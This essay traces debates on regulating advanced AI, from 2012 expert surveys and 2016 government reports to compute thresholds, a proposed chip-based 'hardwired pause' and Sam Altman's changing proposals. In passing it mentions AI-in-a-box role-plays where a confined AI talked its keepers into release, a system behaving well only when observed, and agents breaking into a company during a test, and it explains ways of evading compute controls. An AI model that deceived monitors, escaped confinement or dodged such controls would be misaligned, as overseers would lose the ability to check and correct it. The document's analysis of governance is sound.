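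In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such a machine, or ticked "never". Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied.

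| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
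| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The 2040 median depends heavily on people who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence. They made up over two-fifths of the sample, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to that goal. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because some people chose dates very far in the future, and that figure excludes the seven who ticked "never".

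Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether the sceptics' absence had skewed the result, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied. Only three more answered, too few to settle the question, and all three expected the machine earlier than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to measure opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions. They concluded that people should research superintelligence "before it is too late", but they did not ask for legislation.

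Etzioni ran a rival survey in 2016 for an article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He asked AAAI fellows one question, about when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" while a quarter chose "never". He counted anything beyond 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change. They were right that a person can think a danger is both distant and serious. But their own evidence was thin too. They reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers gave at least a 15% chance to a bad outcome, without mentioning that only 29 such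 people had answered. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on the need for data, and that the rest would become clear with time.

Neither survey is enough to determine when a legislature should begin. Suppose that in 2015 a government had believed the Müller and Bostrom figures and expected a law to take seven years from proposal to enforcement. The law would have taken effect in 2022, eighteen years before the median date of 2040 for human-level machines. But the typical respondent also gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist by 2022. Whether a 10% chance of being late is acceptable depends on how bad being late would be, which a survey about dates does not measure. Human-level machines did not arrive by 2022, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave them a 10% chance.

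### Four official answers

Public bodies considered the question in 2016. The first panel of Stanford University's long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), made up of 17 experts, reported in September. Its members included two prominent sceptics, Brooks and Etzioni, as well as Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021), a later edition of the report's chapter on law, records the panel's consensus that "attempts to regulate “AI” in general would be misguided".

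The panel thought a general AI law would be just as misguided later as in 2016, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ from one field to another. It expected various industries to need their own rules, and it wanted government to acquire the expertise to write them.

AI100's *Overview* deals briefly with the long-term danger, saying there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell complained that the panel offered no argument for "probably even possible", and he was surprised to see AI researchers bet against the success of their own field. The panel's case for industry rules does not depend on that claim.

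The panel did offer some advice on legislating without knowing how AI would develop. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* describes a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but also required transparency and backed this with real enforcement, and companies there hired professional privacy staff and took more responsibility. If the same holds for AI, legislators can write a useful law without foreseeing the technology in detail, by setting the goal, requiring disclosure and leaving the method open. The panel added that governments would have to keep re-evaluating their policies, because nobody could foresee AI's effects clearly.

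On 12 October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report said most people who responded to the government's request for comments thought that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time". The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, quoted this as the report's own position. The council's committee on technology did hold a similar view. It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

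The committee reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for long-term research. This is a sensible answer to Ng, since it identifies productive work that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. It is a less convincing answer to Russell, because if a licensing body or a treaty takes ten years to set up, a government that takes the danger seriously should start earlier than one that does not.

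On the same day in London, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of backbench members of Parliament, published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but vital that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions begin at once. It asked for a standing commission on AI to carry out that scrutiny. Of the three reports, this one came closest to arguing only that it was too early to legislate.

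The European Parliament went further on 16 February 2017, when its members voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for legislation on robots. They wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and new rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. They called it "vitally important for the legislature to consider" the legal and ethical effects of the technology while it was still emerging, without stifling innovation. The resolution had no legal force, and its main proposals concerned the use of robots rather than research towards more capable AI.

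The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics also illustrates both halves of Collingridge's problem. Its most controversial proposal was that the Commission should consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which could be liable for the damage they caused. Hundreds of experts objected, and the EU never adopted the idea. When the Commission did draft an AI law, in 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared. That supports the argument that people drafting laws early would miss what mattered most. But the timing also supports starting early, because the AI Act entered into force seven and a half years after the Parliament's vote, and legislators were able to add the new rules in time because they already had a draft.

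### Musk and the governors

Elon Musk was much firmer in 2017 than he had been at MIT. On 15 July he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which government had to be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive". He said a regulator usually appears only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested for years. He thought this tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, which could hurt many individuals but not destroy civilisation. He argued that with AI, a government that waited to react would be too late.

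Musk directly denied that there would be time to act later, and his argument did not depend on a date. He was less clear about what he wanted a legislature to enact. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he still did not understand what kind of regulation Musk meant, beyond slowing down. Musk replied that government should first learn as much as possible about the subject, and that a regulator could then write rules.

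Rodney Brooks made Ducey's objection more sharply a few days later, in an interview with TechCrunch. He argued that a regulation is pointless unless it changes something people are doing now, so Musk should be able to name the behaviour he wanted to change. This is a fair test for a rule about how to build AI, and Musk had no answer to it. It works less well against what Musk had proposed to Ducey. An agency that requires companies to report what they are building changes what they do, and it does not need to know beforehand what it will find.

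Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, objected to the warnings themselves and called predictions of doom irresponsible. In an exchange that Russell quotes, he said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell answered that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He added that accidents such as Chernobyl had prevented much of the nuclear industry's growth, so people who want the benefits of a technology have a reason to care about its risks. Zuckerberg's remark also did not address Musk's proposal, since an agency that studies AI would not prevent people from using safer cars.

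Etzioni, by contrast, responded in the *New York Times* that September by proposing three requirements for AI in use. An AI system should obey the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without permission. So one of the best-known sceptics opposed restrictions on AI research, as Russell had in 2014, but did not think it too early to legislate on AI in general.

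By the end of 2017, most of these people agreed that governments should know more about AI. AI100's experts wanted expertise in government, the White House committee wanted companies to tell officials about approaching milestones, and the British members of Parliament wanted a commission. Only Musk wanted a regulator to gather the information. In practice, they disagreed about whether officials could learn enough by asking companies or needed the legal power to make them answer.

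### The argument in 2026

Expert forecasts have moved in both directions since then. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, included people who had answered a similar survey three years earlier. It found that their combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of AI researchers with a median forecast of 2042. The samples differ, so the change does not measure how far any one person's opinion moved. But a legislature that had timed its work by the 2019 forecast would have had to bring its plans forward by more than three decades to match the 2026 one.

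Other experts still expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of experts and practised forecasters, published "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" in June 2026. The median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the date without it would be later. The definition of AGI was also more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

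These surveys leave little support for Ng's claim that the danger was "hundreds of years" away, though someone who said "a few decades" in 2015 could still be right. They are poor evidence on whether anyone can foresee how the dangerous systems will work, a question on which Müller and Bostrom's older poll is more useful. When asked which research approaches would contribute most, 47.9% of its respondents chose cognitive science and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems. A law based on the most popular answer would have targeted the wrong field, so the sceptics had a good case on this point. Their case is weaker now that governments can examine the systems in question.

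If AI speeds up AI research, a dangerous system could follow a clear warning sooner than a legislature could act. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence for such a speedup is still weak, because both companies measured themselves, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still directed the work at both companies. Doing more of the research with AI also does not guarantee proportionally faster progress.

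A predicted date for human-level AI would be an odd deadline for legislation in any case, because systems well short of that level can do things a government may want to prevent. In July 2026, for example, before any of the median dates in these surveys had arrived, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test.

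## Whether a regulator could define AI and detect its development

A law regulating AI research in 2015 would have had to define AI, and someone would have had to enforce it. Scherer expected both to be difficult. He found no definition of AI that experts generally accepted, let alone one suitable for a law, and he thought people could do much of the research without regulators noticing. These problems applied to licensing as much as to a moratorium, regardless of how near the danger was.

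### Defining AI

AI is hard to define because "intelligence" is hard to define. Humans are the only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent, so most definitions compare the machine with a person. The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig groups eight definitions of AI by whether the system thinks like a human, acts like a human, thinks rationally or acts rationally.

Any of these definitions would quickly have caused problems for a legislator. An inspector could run Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to convince a questioner that it is human, but a statute based on it would have covered a good chatbot and missed C-Path, the program that judged the outlook of cancer patients. Scherer objected that "acts rationally" covers both too much and too little. It includes chess programs and the computer opponents in video games, which act rationally within their rules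 but which nobody needs protection from. It excludes programs that act irrationally, which may be more dangerous because their behaviour is harder to predict. Defining AI as a machine that pursues goals does not help either, because even a simple stamping machine has a goal if a goal is just an end that someone can state.

The everyday meaning of "AI" also shifts as machines improve. Chess once seemed to require intelligence. Computers could play it passably by the 1960s, and after one beat the best player in the world in 1997, people concluded that it had not required intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". A law that relied on the everyday meaning would have stopped applying to each system at about the time people began to use it.

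Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if a human performed them, a definition he admitted was circular and which arguably covers a pocket calculator. He accepted these flaws because courts work with imprecise terms all the time and any legal definition covers slightly too much or too little. That reasoning works well for liability, where a judge can settle a borderline case after someone has been harmed, but less well for a licence or a moratorium, because a researcher needs to know before starting whether the work is legal.

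Lawmakers have since tried to narrow the target to "frontier AI", but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that this term has no agreed definition either. The commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit define it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under that definition, an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI because a competitor has released a better one.

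### Four obstacles to detection

Scherer described AI research as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. It is discreet because it needs little visible infrastructure. A nuclear or chemical plant has a large site and staff, so officials can easily find out who is creating the risk and where. But in 2015, anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a student's bedroom or the lobby of a train station.

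The contributors can also be scattered, which is what he meant by diffuse. His example was scikit-learn, free machine learning software that its users improve. By mid-April 2015 they had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, India and the United States. Such contributors may have no contract with one another, and some are anonymous. A regulator in any one country could have reached only a few of them.

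"Discrete" means that different people can make the parts of a system at different times without coordinating. A developer might combine free software such as scikit-learn with commercial programs and another company's hardware. The people who wrote the free software often cannot know who will use it. An inspector who examined each part separately might find nothing to object to, because the risk appears only when someone puts the parts together.

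Opacity means that an AI system's flaws may be hidden. Mechanics and parts suppliers understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts work together. But if the seller of an AI system keeps its code secret, customers and companies that build the system into their own products may be unable to find defects. Scherer suggested that a law could require sellers to publish their code and specifications. This would help less with neural networks, because nobody can read their learned numbers as instructions.

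He concluded that a company could move its research abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive, and that a single American state could regulate only a small fraction of the work.

These examples describe ordinary software accurately, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous AI. Someone who corrects a line of scikit-learn is contributing to AI research but is nowhere near building a superintelligence. A regulator worried about Bostrom's scenario could have ignored almost everyone Scherer described, as long as the few most capable projects were easy to find.

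### The lone inventor

Scherer believed regulation was possible mainly because he thought the most significant AI projects would be easy to find. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind and bought more than a dozen AI and robotics companies in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had large projects. One person could still do AI research on a home computer, but big companies had more money and staff. If the trend towards large corporate projects continued, he argued, the most significant advances would come from organisations that regulators and courts could easily identify.

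Altman similarly wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that "a lone wolf in a garage" could be the first to build a superhuman machine, but that "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources" was more likely to do it first.

Neither of them ruled out a lone inventor. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, a regulator cannot tolerate even one such inventor, whereas most laws, such as tax laws, still work when a few people evade them. So it matters whether a person working alone could build a superintelligence, which in 2015 depended on how much computing power it would take.

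Nobody knew how much computing power an advanced AI would need, or therefore whether a lone inventor could build one without a regulator noticing. Scherer cited an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 30 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and 20 million times that of an ordinary laptop. Altman suggested counting the brain's 100 trillion connections and assuming that each neuron fires five times a second. If each signal across a connection counts as one operation, the total is only 5 × 10¹⁴ a second. By that count the supercomputer was already almost 70 times faster than a brain, though the laptop was still 10,000 times too slow. Both estimates are for running a mind that has already been designed. Producing one by training turned out to need a lot of computing power too, so lone inventors became much less of a concern.

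### Counting computation

The computation that developers used to train the leading AI models doubled about every six months for 15 years, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). That is 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase. Computation grew much faster than chips improved because developers also tripled their spending every year.

This growth gave regulators something to measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. For a language model, a good estimate of the total is

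training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Predicting each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The fastest supercomputer of 2015 would have needed about 36 years at full speed for this, and the laptop about 24 million years. Someone in a garage could not have trained this model, and it is well behind today's best.

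Two laws now impose duties on developers based on such totals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers who exceed it to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one. Neither law forbids a training run of any size, so neither is a moratorium.

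A compute threshold avoids much of the problem of defining AI. Engineers can calculate before a run starts whether it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators don't have to decide whether the resulting system thinks. A threshold also makes development easier to detect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that officials can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it, largely because so few companies make advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share made by one company, Taiwan's TSMC, at about 90%.

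### What a threshold misses

A law about computation is an attempt to regulate capability, but the same capability takes less computation each year as researchers find better training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. To keep covering equally capable models, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by nearly two-thirds every year. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold partly for this reason.

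Distillation is another way around a rule based on training computation. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Unless the law says otherwise, the count for the small model leaves out the computation used to train the large one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. That difference includes the effects of published ideas, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already shown to work, as well as distillation.

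Reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari program, makes the counting harder. After a language model has learned from text, its developer has it attempt problems repeatedly and rewards the successful attempts. The formula above leaves out this computation. A law can include it, as California's does, but it then needs a point to stop counting. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, described the company's models as essentially in constant training, whereas in the past OpenAI would stop at a certain point. With constant training, the total eventually passes the threshold, but it is hard to say which version of the model the law should apply to.

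Developers can also use more computation on inference, which means running the model after it has been trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP can match frontier models if its operator has it try many times, reason at length or work through a task in many steps. A threshold on training doesn't count this extra computation. But the operator still needs chips and has to pay for the computation again with every task. A small group might get a few impressive results this way, but it could not cheaply offer them to millions of people.

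These weaknesses do not mean that the lone inventor imagined in 2015 could build advanced AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that progress will probably still require large training runs, but questions how far regulators can still rely on them as the main point of control. A government that wants a complete halt faces a more serious problem, because it might need to restrict inference and research on algorithms as well as training, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Restricting research on algorithms would again raise the problem that Scherer described, since people can think of a better training method anywhere.

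### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan to control the chips themselves. The plan, which they called a "hardwired pause", would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years while letting people keep using existing ones.

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain how a pause would work. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations that training needs. These chips could also block any model that had not passed a safety test. One design builds an approved model permanently into the chip. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because models go out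 of date so fast, a drawback that a pause would remove. Owners of the older chips would have to register them, accept checks that they were not using them for training, and eventually give them up.

The plan relies on a very narrow supply chain. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips, but they might not have that power for another ten years. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* notes that competitors could overtake ASML, and Fithian told Nautilus that China can already build the second-best kind of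 machine, though it still needs foreign components.

The chips that companies already own are a more immediate problem. Fithian thinks officials could find most of them through sales and tax records, since a business that buys $10 million of computers wants to deduct the cost. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests a way to let these chips run AI models but not train large ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas a chatbot mostly sends out text. Inspectors could replace the cables between cabinets of chips, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second, 4,000 times less. This would hardly affect a chatbot but would make ordinary large-scale training impractical. Developers would then have a strong reason to invent training methods that need less communication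 between chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports some of this optimism. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, though some would require major investment first. The hardwired pause would probably need such investment, because it requires a new kind of chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so manufacturers would have to design future ones to be bad at training.

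Reinforcement learning complicates this further. When a model attempts thousands of problems, producing the attempts is inference, and only correcting the model afterwards is training. Someone who wanted to cheat could produce the attempts on legal chips and would need fewer illegal ones for the training.

Fithian mainly argues that cheating would have to be enormous to matter. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, and it would be hard to hide that many behind some other activity. The argument is strong at the start of a pause but weakens with time. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, it would improve about 33,000-fold in ten years, and three of those chips could then repeat the Astra run in the same time. If it doubled every 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, the run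 would take about 260 chips. Either number would fit easily in an ordinary building, and someone with a few thousand chips could go well beyond Astra.

Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, since researchers usually test new methods by training models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that a pause could last "a decade or more", but acknowledge that this depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. The ten-year figure therefore depends as much on algorithms improving slowly as on the chips.

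The plan does address one problem with other kinds of pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, but the stock of computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed training late in the pause would catch up with the frozen frontier in less time than one that cheated early. If factories made only inference chips, the stock of chips that could train models would shrink instead, provided nobody found a way to convert the new ones for training.

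The researchers assume that both governments want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. They also accept that a pause could turn today's leading developers into monopolists unless governments regulated them. Critics had raised this concern about freezes in general before the plan appeared. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR for *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. This objection would apply even if the chips worked perfectly. Krueger (2026) shares the plan's emphasis on hardware, arguing in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

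Controls on chips cannot show a regulator what researchers have discovered. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into AI companies, where they could watch employees work and read internal messages, work logs and code. They could enforce narrower rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised, and they might notice a much more efficient training method before anyone used it on a large scale. But they would see only what happened at the companies they inspected. If the method needed just a few hundred chips, the regulator would also have to worry about everyone else who owned that many.

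## Sam Altman's 2015 scheme for supervising developers

In early 2015, Altman proposed a list of rules for government supervision of AI companies in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. Musk, Hawking and Gates had warned about AI over the previous few months but had not described what a regulator should do. Altman asked the US government, and every other government, to regulate the development of what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He thought a great deal would depend on the first SMI, so ideally the rules would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys".

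Altman expected commenters to call the list too vague, and he agreed that it was. He thought governments usually regulate technology too much, but he made an exception where the survival of humanity was at stake. He cited the precedent of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that a private company developed and the US government then classified. He wanted a new agency to do the work because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust over the previous couple of years. He was probably thinking of the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

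### The five parts

The agency would begin by observing progress. Officials would look worldwide for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. They would also observe companies known to be working on SMI. These companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose their methods. This would protect trade secrets, but a company could choose what to demonstrate, and a system of the kind Bostrom feared would behave well while officials were watching.

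Altman's second measure was a set of development safeguards. Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work only on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. Software that improves itself might have to stop after each round until a person let it continue. Outsiders might have to review parts of the code. Altman offered these as examples and did not say how to tell when a project had reached the checkpoint.

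Altman was not very optimistic that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" experiments, role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and typed messages to a volunteer who was supposed to keep it confined. Some volunteers let him out. These games are weak evidence about real machines, because there were only a few and Yudkowsky did not publish what he had typed. They do suggest that an air gap is less secure if the people on the other side talk to the system.

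Code review is the part of Altman's scheme that has aged worst. A reviewer who checked every line of today's training software could still miss a dangerous tendency in the model it produced. In 2015, it was reasonable to imagine that a dangerous flaw would be in the program itself.

The third part was a set of operating rules for the first SMI. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI under development but take no further action. Apart from this detection, it must have no effect on the world. Altman equated the rule against harm with the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. An SMI that followed Asimov's law would have to act against another SMI that threatened humanity, which Altman's other two rules prohibit.

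Altman wrote that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules and that research on them should start at once. The rules might also have made companies prefer to build the second SMI, because a company that spent a fortune on the first could have used it only to detect other SMIs.

Governments would also give a lot of research money to groups that complied, especially those working on safety. They would provide a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI, perhaps some kind of merger between humans and machines, though Altman thought nobody had to settle that yet.

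The scheme had no penalties and did not mention licences. Altman expected it to work through financing, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. He thought a lone inventor was less likely than a funded group to develop advanced AI first, and he doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his two posts, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, who had joined the field in 2014 and now runs Anthropic. The acknowledgement does not show which ideas were Amodei's or whether he agreed with the finished posts.

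### What Altman asked for later

When Altman helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015, he did not ask governments for anything. He returned to the subject of regulation on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and audits by independent experts. Licensing was stricter than his 2015 scheme because a company without a licence could not go ahead with its project.

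Six days later he extended the idea to the whole world in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with Brockman and Sutskever. It proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use, which Altman had not mentioned in 2015, would help it find the projects.

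The three also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, but did not say how to measure that growth. They wanted no licences or audits for companies and open-source projects well below the threshold. They rejected a complete stop. They argued that it would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail, because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build and more groups were attempting it every year.

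In May 2025 Altman sounded quite different before the Senate Commerce Committee. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be disastrous. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. Cruz's question was loaded, and someone can oppose a heavy-handed approval process while supporting a narrow one. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not repeat his request for one.

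In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* still called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It proposed that the leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles, and said that safety research could inform a decision about whether to slow the whole field.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for legislation again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so this was company policy rather than a personal statement by Altman. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. They would apply only to the handful of laboratories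 with the most capable systems.

Lehane also wrote that developers needed shared standards for when to slow down or stop. OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted, and it endorsed four California bills, including one on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors. It had previously declined to endorse some of them, but changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

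Altman's requests therefore changed direction over time. He wanted a supervisory agency in 2015 and licences in 2023, but spoke against prior approval in 2025. In 2026 his company wanted compulsory rules again. Throughout, he and OpenAI preferred rules aimed at the most capable systems, and the recurring question was how much power an official should have to refuse approval.

### Limits relative to people

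In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

In 2015 Altman hoped that operating rules would make the first superhuman system harmless. He now thinks people should also decide how far any system may exceed them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants limits because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals they intend.

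OpenAI proposed to measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token in position i. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

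Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the many techniques in a modern AI system mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. A score for that process should then show how fast the underlying ability is growing. He published OpenAI's scores, although this showed competitors where the company stood.

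The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the figures on thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but objected that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released before 2026.

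His other objection is that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores, since they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, e⁻⁴⁰⁰, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The first has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, and the second has a perplexity of e¹·⁶, or about 5.0, although it predicts the passage no better. Laboratories could correct for this by agreeing on a test passage and measuring per character.

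It would be harder to decide which score is dangerous. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare a model with people, because language models became better than people at guessing the next word long before they could do most human work. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations too, and it thinks the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

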